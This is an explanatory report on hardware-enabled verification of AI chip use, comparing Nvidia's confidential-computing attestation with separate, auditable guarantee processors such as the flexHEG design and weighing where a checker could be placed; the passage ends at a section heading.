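# Separate, auditable processors for checking how AI chips are used

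## What has to be proved about AI chips, and to whom

Verifying how someone uses AI chips means giving an outside party good grounds to believe a statement about what those chips have computed. Several existing and proposed AI rules depend on such statements because they apply above a certain amount of computation, which usually only the chips' owner can see. The owner can report a figure, but regulators, customers and foreign governments then have to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have been looking for hardware that would give them better grounds than the owner's word. One proposal is to run the check on a small dedicated processor, separate from the AI chip, that all sides can inspect. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is one such design, and it puts the processor and the AI chip together inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

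### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed for drawing images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training AI systems. Engineers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

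One accelerator is far too slow for the largest models, so operators mount several in each server and link a data centre full of servers into a cluster, using a fast network that lets thousands of chips share one job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave a typical figure of more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the most capable systems of its time.

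Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the accelerators run examples through a neural network, calculate how far its output missed the target, adjust the network's internal numbers (its weights) and repeat. Chips that share a training run must keep exchanging their corrections, so the network connecting the chips is very important. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers requests. A single answer takes little computation, but an operator may run many copies of a model for months. The same accelerators can do both kinds of work, and some workloads combine them. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model first generates answers, which is inference, and is then trained using the scores those answers receive.

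### Why rules attach to chips

Unlike data, algorithms and trained models, chips are not easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing computing power on four properties. First, outsiders can detect large projects, because these need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Second, chips are physical objects, so an owner or a government can keep people away from them. Third, computation can be counted in units. Fourth, few firms make the chips. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication and ASML among the makers of the manufacturing equipment. They also cite an estimate that, as of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced (0.00025 per cent) were high-end data-centre AI chips. A rule that covered only those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

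The third property needs the most work. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. Measuring and reporting have entered the law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training above 10^26. But verification has lagged. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

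Even a perfectly verified measurement of training computation can fail to serve its purpose, because developers can transfer a large model's abilities into a smaller one, or use less computation in training and more at inference. Ansari lists both among the ways around a training threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats choosing a good technical rule as a separate problem that verification does not solve.

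### The claims a checker might verify

Hardware-enabled governance uses functions built securely into computing hardware to support rules on how people develop and run AI. These functions may only make activity visible to an outsider, or they may also block what a rule forbids. Consumer electronics already contain similar functions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the iPhone's on-chip mechanisms, which block unauthorised applications from being installed, and the security modules that some multiplayer games use to prevent cheating.

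To verify a limit on the size of training runs, a checker for AI chips would have to distinguish one large run from other work that uses as many operations. Suppose a site holds 100,000 accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and its owner pledges that no training run will exceed 10^26 operations. Together the accelerators perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a run on the whole site would reach the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run on a tenth of the site would take about 290 days. Over a year the site could perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations, more than twelve times the cap, and the owner would still have kept the pledge if the work was all inference or a series of smaller, unrelated runs.

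So a meter on the whole site cannot settle the matter. The verifier has to know which operations belong to which run, and that draws in several other claims:

- Where the chips are. If 10,000 of them have left the site, a check on the rest says nothing about them. Location also matters by itself under export controls, where an owner may want to show that chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer.
- Which chips exchange data with which. This bounds the size of any single run.
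- How much computation a training run used, added up across all its chips and over its whole history. An owner could otherwise stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, save the weights and resume under another name.
- Whether a given workload is training or inference.
- Which model is running. A safety test on one model is no comfort if the operator then deploys another.
- How a model scored on an agreed test, and whether the result is authentic.

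*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) provides a useful standard for all of these. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. This standard doesn't require mathematical certainty. Even so, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying chip location and computing workloads among the problems that still need research.

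Proposals differ in how much the verifier must learn about each workload. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set fairly coarse goals, such as finding the chips and showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers aggregate information of this sort insufficient against a state that cheats in secret. His system would capture evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. This evidence could be used to check almost any rule, including one that permits a model but forbids certain uses of it. Collecting it would also expose far more confidential material to the checking system. For the pledge in the example, the coarse approach may be enough,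 provided that nobody can disguise training as something else.

For every item on the list, Baker and colleagues distinguish between declared and undeclared uses of chips. The verifier must test whether declarations are true, and must also look for undeclared uses, which may be on spare capacity at a known site or at a site nobody has disclosed. A cheat will pick whichever route is least likely to be detected. A checker fitted to the 100,000 accelerators can help verify the declared work and detect undeclared use of spare capacity, but it cannot find an undisclosed data centre, so any agreement that uses checkers needs some other way of looking for one.

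### How a machine can convince a distant party

The party that makes a claim about its chips is the prover, and the party that needs convincing is the verifier. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security. In the example, the prover is the site's owner or the government behind the owner. The prover knows everything about the workload and wants to reveal as little as possible, because the code, training data and weights are all worth stealing.

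Most schemes rely on digital signatures. A device holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. An attestation is a signed message in which a device reports its identity and the software it is running.

An attestation is only as trustworthy as whatever authenticates the key and the software. The component at the bottom of that chain, which everyone has to take on trust, is called the root of trust. On Nvidia's H100, as Ansari describes it, the chain begins with keys fused into the chip at manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries a valid signature. It can then issue reports that a second processor verifies. If a key at the bottom were forged, every later signature would be untrustworthy, even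 if the verifier checked the mathematics carefully.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it runs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove a model's score on a particular test without handing over the model. But current TEEs rely on the manufacturer being honest and are not secure against physical attack, as *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) stresses.

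A cryptographic commitment, by contrast, uses a mathematical function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. In Cankaya's scheme, the verifier receives signed hashes of the workload evidence while the evidence stays with the prover. Later the verifier picks some records at random and challenges the prover to enter them into a secure environment for examination. If the prover has changed a record in the meantime, its hash no longer matches. A matching hash doesn't show that the record was true when the prover committed to it, so the verifier also needs a trustworthy source for the record or a way to test it.

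### Three settings

How much the hardware has to prove depends largely on who is asking. A domestic regulator can send inspectors, demand documents and punish a false report. It can often rely on the chip's maker too, especially when the maker is subject to the same law. The company being checked can go to court if officials misuse what they learn, though O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could expose trade secrets or give governments a new means of surveillance. Because the regulator has other ways to check and enforce, the hardware can be fairly modest. Ansari proposes adapting the performance counters already on AI chips for near-term domestic use with cooperative providers, but rates them the weakest option against an adversary.

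Either a cloud provider or its customer can be the prover. The provider is the prover when a customer wants evidence that its code runs unaltered and that the provider cannot read its data. Chip firms developed TEEs roughly for this market, where both sides trust the manufacturer and are bound by a contract, and the customer does not usually expect the provider to attack its own chips in a laboratory. CNAS cautions that commercial TEEs are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. When a government makes cloud companies report on their clients, as the revoked US order did for foreign customers training large models, the customer becomes the prover and the provider acts on the regulator's behalf.

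Two rival states have almost none of this. They share no court, and the chip's maker is based in one of the two countries or in an ally of one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) observes that a trusted third party could in theory inspect both sides and publish only its findings on compliance, but that one all major powers would accept is extremely hard to find or create. If the site in the example is in China and its accelerators are American, Washington cannot take the owner's word, and Beijing has to wonder whether an American monitoring function also copies model weights. If the site is in the United States instead, the American manufacturer's signature does little to reassure Beijing.

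Cankaya assumes, as a worst case, that each government colludes with all its companies, that the prover tries to cheat and that the verifier tries to steal. He concludes that neither state should rely on any digital device it did not make and assemble itself, even after inspecting it. Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful. They think both sides could trust a device if its design were fully open to audit, its enclosure could withstand a state's attacks and all parties could monitor its supply chain. The central disagreement about separate checkers is whether rivals can ever share a trusted chip, a question that barely arises in the other two settings.

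### Covert and overt adversaries

Rivals may still differ in how openly they are willing to cheat. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell described a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it won't be caught. It falls between two older models in cryptography: the semi-honest participant, who follows the procedure, and the malicious one, who will do anything. They thought the covert model fitted many business, political and diplomatic dealings, where being caught is itself damaging.

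Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements. Cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is greater than the expected gain. If a state would gain 10 units from a secret training run and lose 50 if exposed, any detection probability above one in five should deter it. Repeated checks also help the verifier. Suppose the owner of the example site runs a forbidden job for 29 days and faces one check a day, each with a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. If the checks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9^29, or just under 5 per cent.

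Repeated checks may well not be independent. A state can build a replica of the monitoring equipment, as Cankaya acknowledges, and rehearse in private until it has an attack that works reliably. An attack that defeats one check will probably defeat the next. Deterrence also weakens if a cheating state can blame a malfunction, since a mismatched hash might come from fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes learning the typical false alarms through testing and agreeing in advance on steps of further disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice.

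A checker can do its job against a covert adversary by leaving evidence. Ansari argues for this standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than for unbreakable hardware. An overt adversary does not fear exposure, so it sends the inspectors home, disconnects the monitors and carries on. Evidence of cheating then only warns others, unless the hardware can also stop the chips from working. Others may have little time to respond. A forbidden run started from scratch on the example site would need 29 days to reach the cap, but an owner who had lawfully brought a run to 9 × 10^25 operations before expelling the inspectors would pass the cap in less than three days.

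## Why an AI chip is a poor witness to its own use

The cheapest checker for a data centre would be the accelerators already in it. Nvidia's recent GPUs contain secret keys, security processors and counters that track their arithmetic, so it might seem that new software would be enough to verify their use. Proposals for a separate checker depend on an argument against relying on the accelerator in this way:

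1. A guarantee is only as good as the parts that have to work honestly for it to hold.
2. An accelerator is so large, so secret and so heavily tuned for speed that outsiders cannot audit it.
3. The accelerator's maker and its operator may each have an interest in the result of the check.
4. A small processor with one job can be published and inspected without giving away the accelerator's secrets.

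If all four premises hold, the small processor looks like the better place to run the check. But some premises are much better supported than others, and the argument also depends on a condition missing from the list, about how the small processor gets its information.

### Everything that has to work

The trusted computing base is everything that can break a guarantee if it is faulty or compromised. For a claim about AI chips, it can include the chip's circuits, its firmware (the low-level code that runs it), its keys, the factory that made it and anyone who can sign an update. Premise 1 is therefore close to true by definition.

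Suppose a guarantee relies on eight parts and a verifier is 98 per cent sure that each one is free of serious faults. If the faults are independent, the verifier can be only about 85 per cent sure that all eight are free of them. Removing parts therefore reduces the risk of accidental faults. It helps much less against a dishonest company that supplies every part, because one decision by that company could corrupt them all. A verifier worried about dishonesty also has to consider how many separate parties are involved.

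A figure from an untrusted accelerator still has some value if it can be checked against a power meter. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Part II*, the technical volume of the flexHEG proposal, that an attacker who faces several independent sources of data has to falsify all of them. Power consumption is one such source, since it is difficult to fake without physical changes to the hardware.

### From a fused key to a signed report

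Nvidia calls its GPUs' TEE features confidential computing. They work only if the server also has an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose contents the server's owner cannot read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how attestation works on an H100, and at every step the verifier has to take something on trust from Nvidia.

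Nvidia fuses a unique private key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for it. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. The verifier has to trust that Nvidia kept no copy, and that it certified only keys inside genuine, unaltered GPUs.

When the GPU starts, a chain of small security processors loads the firmware in stages. Each piece must have a valid Nvidia signature before it can run. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, points out that a signature proves where the firmware came from but cannot rule out vulnerabilities. A signature also cannot rule out a function that Nvidia put there on purpose.

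The GPU then derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements (hashes) of its firmware. The attestation key signs reports, and the fused key signs a certificate for it. At this step, the verifier relies on closed circuits and closed start-up code to measure the firmware that is running.

Next, a verification program inside the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU to Nvidia's root certificate. The program uses its own copy of the root so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It also queries an Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, and the verifier has to trust the service's answers.

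Finally, the GPU sends its signed report. It holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The program downloads Nvidia's list of approved hashes and compares it with the report. A match means that the GPU is running firmware Nvidia approved, but the verifier has seen only a hash of that firmware and has to trust Nvidia about what it does. Customers can also use Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service for the comparison, but then they trust Nvidia to carry out the check as well.

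If everything matches, the user can start using the GPU and release secrets to the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts a model. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. After that, the verifier relies on the hardware to keep the firmware unchanged until the next reset. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that it will.

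This gives a cloud customer useful assurance with little loss of performance. In Nvidia's own tests on its B300 chips, switching the protection on reduced a language model's output by between 1 and 7.5 per cent. But it is not nearly enough to verify a pledge to keep every training run below 10^26 operations, because the report identifies the GPU, its firmware and its settings but does not count operations or record whether the work was training or inference.

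Software can fill part of this gap. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on signed records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys sign a record of the software first loaded on the machine, and another key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check what ran. This makes a workload record harder to falsify, but it doesn't stop a developer from running other software that keeps no record.

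The performance counters that Ansari would adapt for domestic regulation are not an easy remedy either. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables them in its full confidential mode, because an outsider could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A compute meter therefore can't currently get the figures it would need in the mode that best protects the workload. Nvidia could presumably change this, since it leaves the counters on in a mode for software developers.

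### What Nvidia's protection covers

A large training run needs thousands of GPUs, so it matters how many one protected environment can hold. Nertney and Mandakolathur give a limit of eight for both Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia says that the Vera Rubin NVL72, from the newer Rubin generation, extends confidential computing across a full rack. VentureBeat reported that this system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection between its processors.

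| Nvidia system | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, eight-GPU server | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, eight-GPU server | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

A site with 100,000 Rubin GPUs would still have nearly 1,400 racks. To verify one run across all of them, somebody has to combine the evidence from every rack and check that each report comes from the machine it is supposed to describe. Nvidia has a method for confidential work across several machines, but Nertney and Gilson (2026), two of its engineers, told a conference in June that hard problems remain. They listed inconsistent implementations across the industry, gaps in the standards for attestation policy, and the difficulty of binding separate components so that nobody can relay or substitute a report.

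Physical protection has a clearer limit. Nertney and Mandakolathur claim resistance to "basic physical attacks", such as placing a device on the connection between two components to record traffic, but they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu, Stephen and colleagues explain that these include opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside, which Nvidia protects with access rules rather than encryption. In its threat model, Nvidia treats such an attack as highly impractical, and an attempt could easily destroy the chip. That may be enough for a cloud customer, but it is much less reassuring when the attacker is a government that owns 100,000 GPUs and can afford to ruin hundreds of them while practising.

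In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that defeated attestation on Intel and AMD server processors, and also Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those processors. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both replied that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their products' threat model. This is a strong reason not to rest an agreement between rival states on today's trusted execution environments (TEEs), but a weaker reason to build a separate checker, because an operator could also take a small processor to a laboratory and attack it there. Physical protection has to come from a secure enclosure, which could just as well surround an accelerator that checks itself.

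### How far outsiders can inspect an accelerator

The difficulties that Gu, Valdez and colleagues had in studying the H100 are good evidence for premise 2. Nvidia has published the source code of its main driver and of some attestation tools, but most of the rest is closed. The researchers modified the open driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, then compared the results with Nvidia's patents, which were hard to interpret because of their broad legal wording. They still could not establish which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because the patents and a talk at an Nvidia conference differed on this. Gu and colleagues conclude that this makes no difference to security, because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. But that conclusion relies on trusting Nvidia, so it won't satisfy someone who is still deciding whether to.

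The design is also very complicated. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia added its new protections on top of older components so that existing programs would keep working. Gu and colleagues found six kinds of data path between the virtual machine and the GPU, and listed 44 keys that protect them. They could not assess the path used by CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, because the relevant code is closed source.

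The pressure for speed also makes chips harder to secure. Petrie and Aarne point out that security in high-performance processors is one of many priorities, some of which conflict, and that researchers sometimes find serious TEE flaws that can be exploited without a physical attack. They are writing about CPUs, but GPU makers face at least as much pressure for speed.

Even so, "cannot audit" is a bit too strong. Gu and colleagues reconstructed a good deal from outside, and much of what stopped them was Nvidia's secrecy. A regulator in Nvidia's home country might be able to demand the missing documents, though a foreign rival could not. With full disclosure, auditors would still have to understand a design of 80 billion transistors.

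### Who might want a false result

An operator that plans to break a rule has an obvious interest in falsifying the evidence. The maker's interest is less direct. Operators are its customers, so it might lose sales if a check limits what they can do with its chips. The maker also answers to a government, which might want it to overlook violations at home or to collect secrets abroad, a suspicion Chinese officials have already voiced about Nvidia's chips. None of this shows that a maker would cheat, but a verifier who cannot rule it out gains little from evidence that relies on the maker's signature from beginning to end.

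In *flexHEG*, a talk on the principles behind the design, Davidad says the chip's owner must be confident that the checker will not become a tool for covert surveillance, even after later updates. The governing authority must also be confident that the checker can block forbidden computations whatever the owner tries, even with secret help from a foreign government. One company could satisfy both requirements only if both sides trusted it.

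Premise 3 is therefore strong between rival states but fairly weak elsewhere. Cloud customers and domestic regulators can often rely on the chip's maker, so better attestation on the accelerator may be enough for them.

Even a completely honest chip maker may have little incentive to build hardware of this kind. The think tank IFP argues that no company in the industry has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives to build it, and certainly not in time for the data centres now under construction. Few customers are likely to ask for hardware that proves an operator's conduct to a foreign government, which is a different job from protecting a customer's data.

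### What a small processor makes possible

Petrie and Aarne expect a dedicated guarantee processor to be much easier to audit than an accelerator. It can be smaller and simpler, it doesn't need to be as fast, and its designers could publish everything without revealing an accelerator maker's trade secrets. Open designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, already exist. Small programs are also easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. Davidad argues that HACMS, a US military research project from 2013 to 2017, showed that people can write software with no exploitable bugs. He is less sure about protecting hardware from physical and electromagnetic attack.

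The processor's minimum size depends on what it has to do. Ansari describes an earlier proposal by Petrie for a security block that does little more than check licences and count down an allowance of computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, about one two-millionth of the number in an H100. Petrie and Aarne are much more ambitious for the guarantee processor, and would like it to be able to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. That would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Such a processor would itself be a considerable AI chip, and its designers would be under pressure to make it fast.

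So premise 4 is convincing for a checker that mostly verifies signatures, compares hashes and applies simple rules, but it becomes less convincing with each demanding task the checker takes on. Publishing a design also doesn't show that the chip in a particular server matches it, so inspectors have to check that by other means.

### Opening the cores already on the chip

One objection to adding a separate processor is that AI chips already contain small processors that might do the checking. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, on each GPU. One of the processors built from these cores has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers, and Petrie and Aarne report that the cores' security logic appears to have been formally verified. If Nvidia published the firmware and let outsiders audit it, an update might make checking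 possible years before anyone could design and install a new device.

The cores have direct access to the chip's state, and an operator would find it hard to tamper with signals that never leave the chip. For a domestic rule, this option may well be the best place to start.

If an auditor distrusts the chip's maker, however, published firmware covers only part of what the auditor must check. The auditor would also need to know that the core runs the published code, that its measurements are accurate, and that no other circuit on the chip can override it. All of that depends on the closed silicon around the core. Since the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, Nvidia could also replace the audited version with another. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect firmware to be harder to verify on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor.

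Nvidia could fix much of this in a future chip. It could give the checker its own bounded block, publish the block's circuits as well as its code, document every connection across the boundary, and share control of updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest dedicated open-source blocks like this. Davidad also thinks the checker could share a die (a single piece of silicon) with the accelerator, provided it runs in a separate, isolated domain. He says the early flexHEG design used a separate die because its designers expected to demonstrate it with an existing Nvidia processor. The objection therefore shows that the checker doesn't need its own chip, but an Nvidia core redesigned in this way would still be a separate checker in most important respects.

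### Moving the trust to a new device

Another objection is that a separate checker only shifts trust to a new device, which has its own designers, factory, keys and bugs. If that device just collects and signs the accelerator's figures, the verifier has to trust both devices, which enlarges the trusted computing base.

The checker must also be able to find out what the accelerator is doing without relying on the accelerator's own reports. Petrie and Aarne consider placing the checker on a server's management module, which already has access to data on power use. But that module is not on the main data path, so an attacker could fake its readings more easily. They prefer an interlock, in which data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the checker. IFP says an interlock would make verification possible without trusting the rest of the hardware. That seems optimistic, since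 the data entering and leaving a chip does not directly reveal the arithmetic inside, but an interlock would at least provide some evidence that does not depend on the accelerator's own reports.

If this condition is met, moving trust from the AI chip to a separate device can be worthwhile. The parties can agree on the new device's design, which they could never do for an Nvidia GPU. They could also buy checking processors from several manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three of them and accepting the answer that at least two give. They warn, however, that one compromised processor might be enough to sabotage the accelerator's work.

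The new device also creates risks. Ansari calls an enclosed guarantee processor a single point of failure. If it can stop an accelerator, a bug or a stolen update key could shut down a whole data centre. If it has access to model weights, it becomes an attractive target for spies. An owner who had no reason to fear the original GPU might reasonably object to both risks.

Cankaya holds that neither rival should rely on a digital device it did not make and assemble itself. If so, the argument would fail when applied to rival states, even if the checker were tiny and completely open, because each side would need its own equipment. The reply to this objection therefore holds only if rivals can share a trusted chip, which the four premises do not establish.

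### Four meanings of "separable"

People who call for a separable checker may want its design, manufacture, physical package or control to be separate. The argument supports some of these more strongly than others.

The case for a separate checker is strongest on design. Auditors can examine a checker thoroughly only if it has its own specification and a clear boundary, and its designers can publish the design only if doing so doesn't reveal the accelerator's secrets. A self-contained design also lets inspectors study the checker on its own.

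The case for putting the checker under separate control is almost as strong where the parties distrust the chip's maker. Nvidia certifies the keys, signs the firmware and publishes the list of approved versions for its current GPUs. If it had the same powers over the checker, even the most careful audit would be valid only until the next firmware update. This argument does not establish who should hold those powers instead.

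The case for making the checking processor in a separate factory depends on who is verifying. A regulator that trusts the accelerator's factory doesn't need another one. A rival state might worry that the factory has altered the checking processor, and would want either one from a different source or a reliable way to compare finished chips with the published design.

A separate package has the least support. Engineers could add one to accelerators already in use, and inspectors could see every wire connecting it to the accelerator, but a dishonest operator could attack those wires. An open, isolated block on the accelerator's own die would avoid this exposure and could still be designed and controlled separately. Even a state that insisted on a different factory might not need a different package, because Petrie and Aarne also consider making the guarantee processor as a chiplet, a small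 die that manufacturers can mount beside the accelerator's die in the same package.

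## Choosing how far to separate the checker from the chip

The checker could be anything from an open block on the accelerator's own die to a card that an operator can pull out of the server. The choice affects what the checker can observe, who has to agree to install it and how many years installation takes. The designers of flexHEG have compared the options in most detail, and their aims for the system can be used to judge each one.

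### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

David Dalrymple, who gave the talk on flexHEG's principles as Davidad, first conceived the system. He wanted AI chips to automatically enforce rules agreed among states, without sending any information to an authority and without any government needing to know who owned a chip or where it was.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, set two essential conditions. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, even by sophisticated physical tampering. Decision-makers should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware, so the checking processor had to be able to run general-purpose programs. The memo described four layers: a secure processor, connections that supply it with information about the workload, a system that detects tampering and disables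 the chip, and a power source that keeps everything working when the mains supply is off. Its target was compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, then commissioned three reports, dated April 2025. Dalrymple wrote the overview with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann. They concluded that parts of Dalrymple's vision were probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a device to test them automatically. Nobody could justify complete trust in the enclosure and the update system until the devices had been widely used. Early devices would therefore probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The memo had promised to make both unnecessary. The overview also made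 automatic enforcement optional, so that an owner could use flexHEG only to prove what its chips had done.

If inspectors will visit anyway, placing the checker where an operator could physically remove it is less of a problem, as long as removing it leaves traces.

### What the design has to achieve

FlexHEG has two components. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against the rules, and the secure enclosure protects both chips from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) keeps the components independent, partly so that different parties can design and make them.

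They listed 25 requirements under six goals. The system should let developers make guarantees about past and future workloads, resist attempts to get round those guarantees, accept only authorised updates, contain no back doors, place little burden on developers, and be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They chose 2027 because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers might still be using the hardware in them after that.

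Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that the acceptable increase in cost is 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require the system and 20 per cent if it has high-level support. For a data centre with 100,000 accelerators that costs $5 billion, or $50,000 per accelerator, those ceilings would be $500 to $1,000, $2,500 and $10,000 per accelerator. Each would have to cover the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the work of fitting them. A checker that replaces a part the operator would have bought anyway has an advantage, because only the difference in price counts towards the ceiling.

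Reliability may be a harder requirement to meet than cost. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Suppose each of those accelerators had a guarantee processor able to halt it, and one false alarm interrupted the whole run. Limiting the added interruptions to one a day would require each processor to average no more than one false alarm about every 44 years. A checker that only signs records would avoid this problem because its mistakes would not stop the work.

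### Six places to put a checker

The least separate option is software in a TEE, such as EQTY Lab's system of signed records. An outside company can write it without changing any hardware, but an operator can avoid it by running other software.

New firmware on the processors already inside the accelerator would have much better access. It could also make the accelerator stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. The regulator could then refuse to renew it without evidence about earlier workloads. One weak point is startup, when an attacker who has replaced the firmware can briefly disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the replacement.

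A dedicated block on the accelerator's die would also keep its signals inside the chip. The factory would make the block and the accelerator together, so a smuggler would find it hard to divert accelerators before they had a checker.

A chiplet would keep the checker in the same package but on its own die. Petrie and Aarne also consider putting the checker in high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside an accelerator's die that hold the weights during training. All leading accelerators use this memory, and only three firms make it (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). But it currently has little or no reprogrammable computing ability, so those firms would have to add some first.

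A plug-in card needs no change to the accelerator. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read its GPUs' memory directly, so a card in a spare slot might be able to inspect a workload. But the data would pass through several other components first, and a skilled attacker might be able to falsify it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing, which is meant to keep spies out, blocked these reads too. A server-management module is also easy to replace, but its readings are easier to fake than an interlock's.

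A replacement network card is on the main data path, so it can serve as an interlock for data travelling between servers. Amazon already fits its own network cards in its Nvidia racks, and Petrie and Aarne consider the card the most promising component for outsiders to modify. The Blackwell racks they describe have about one card for every GPU, so an operator with 100,000 GPUs would have to replace about as many cards.

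The card does not carry traffic that stays inside a rack, where 72 accelerators exchange data over separate connections. This gap hardly matters for the pledge to keep training runs below 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed for the example site, 72 accelerators would take about 110 years to reach the cap. A forbidden run would therefore have to spread across many racks, and its data would pass through the cards unless the operator had another route between racks. The gap matters more for a rule about which model is running, because an inference job can fit inside one rack. To check such a job, the card would have to read the accelerators' memory.

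Petrie and Aarne's assessments compare as follows:

| Placement | What it can observe | Whose help it needs | What outsiders can audit | How easy it is to bypass or detach | How soon it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Code and data loaded into the TEE | Server operator | The software, but not the closed chips beneath it | Very easy: run other software | Soonest; early versions exist |
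| Firmware on existing processors | The chip's internal state, including memory | Maker of the component, which must sign the firmware | The code, if published, but not the closed chip around it | Hard, unless the start-up check is vulnerable | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Dedicated block on the die | The chip's internal state and data moving through it | Accelerator designer | The block, if its design is open | Very hard | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips |
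| Chiplet in the package | Data passing through its connections to the accelerator | Accelerator designer | The whole chiplet, if its design is open | Hard | Probably similar to a block on the die |
| Plug-in card or server-management module | Power use and perhaps memory | Server operator, and perhaps the accelerator's maker for memory access | The whole device, if its design is open | Easy without an enclosure | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
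| Replacement network card | Traffic between servers and perhaps memory | Server operator and often the card's maker | The card, or the checking block inside it, if open | Fairly easy without an enclosure | 2–4 years if integration is easy |

The ranges in the last column have different end points. After two to four years, operators could start to deploy a retrofit or new firmware, but reaching every chip would take longer. The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years ends when chips without the new hardware no longer matter for frontier development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes network taps outside the server, which would separate the checker from the accelerator further than a network card does.

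### What integration gains and costs

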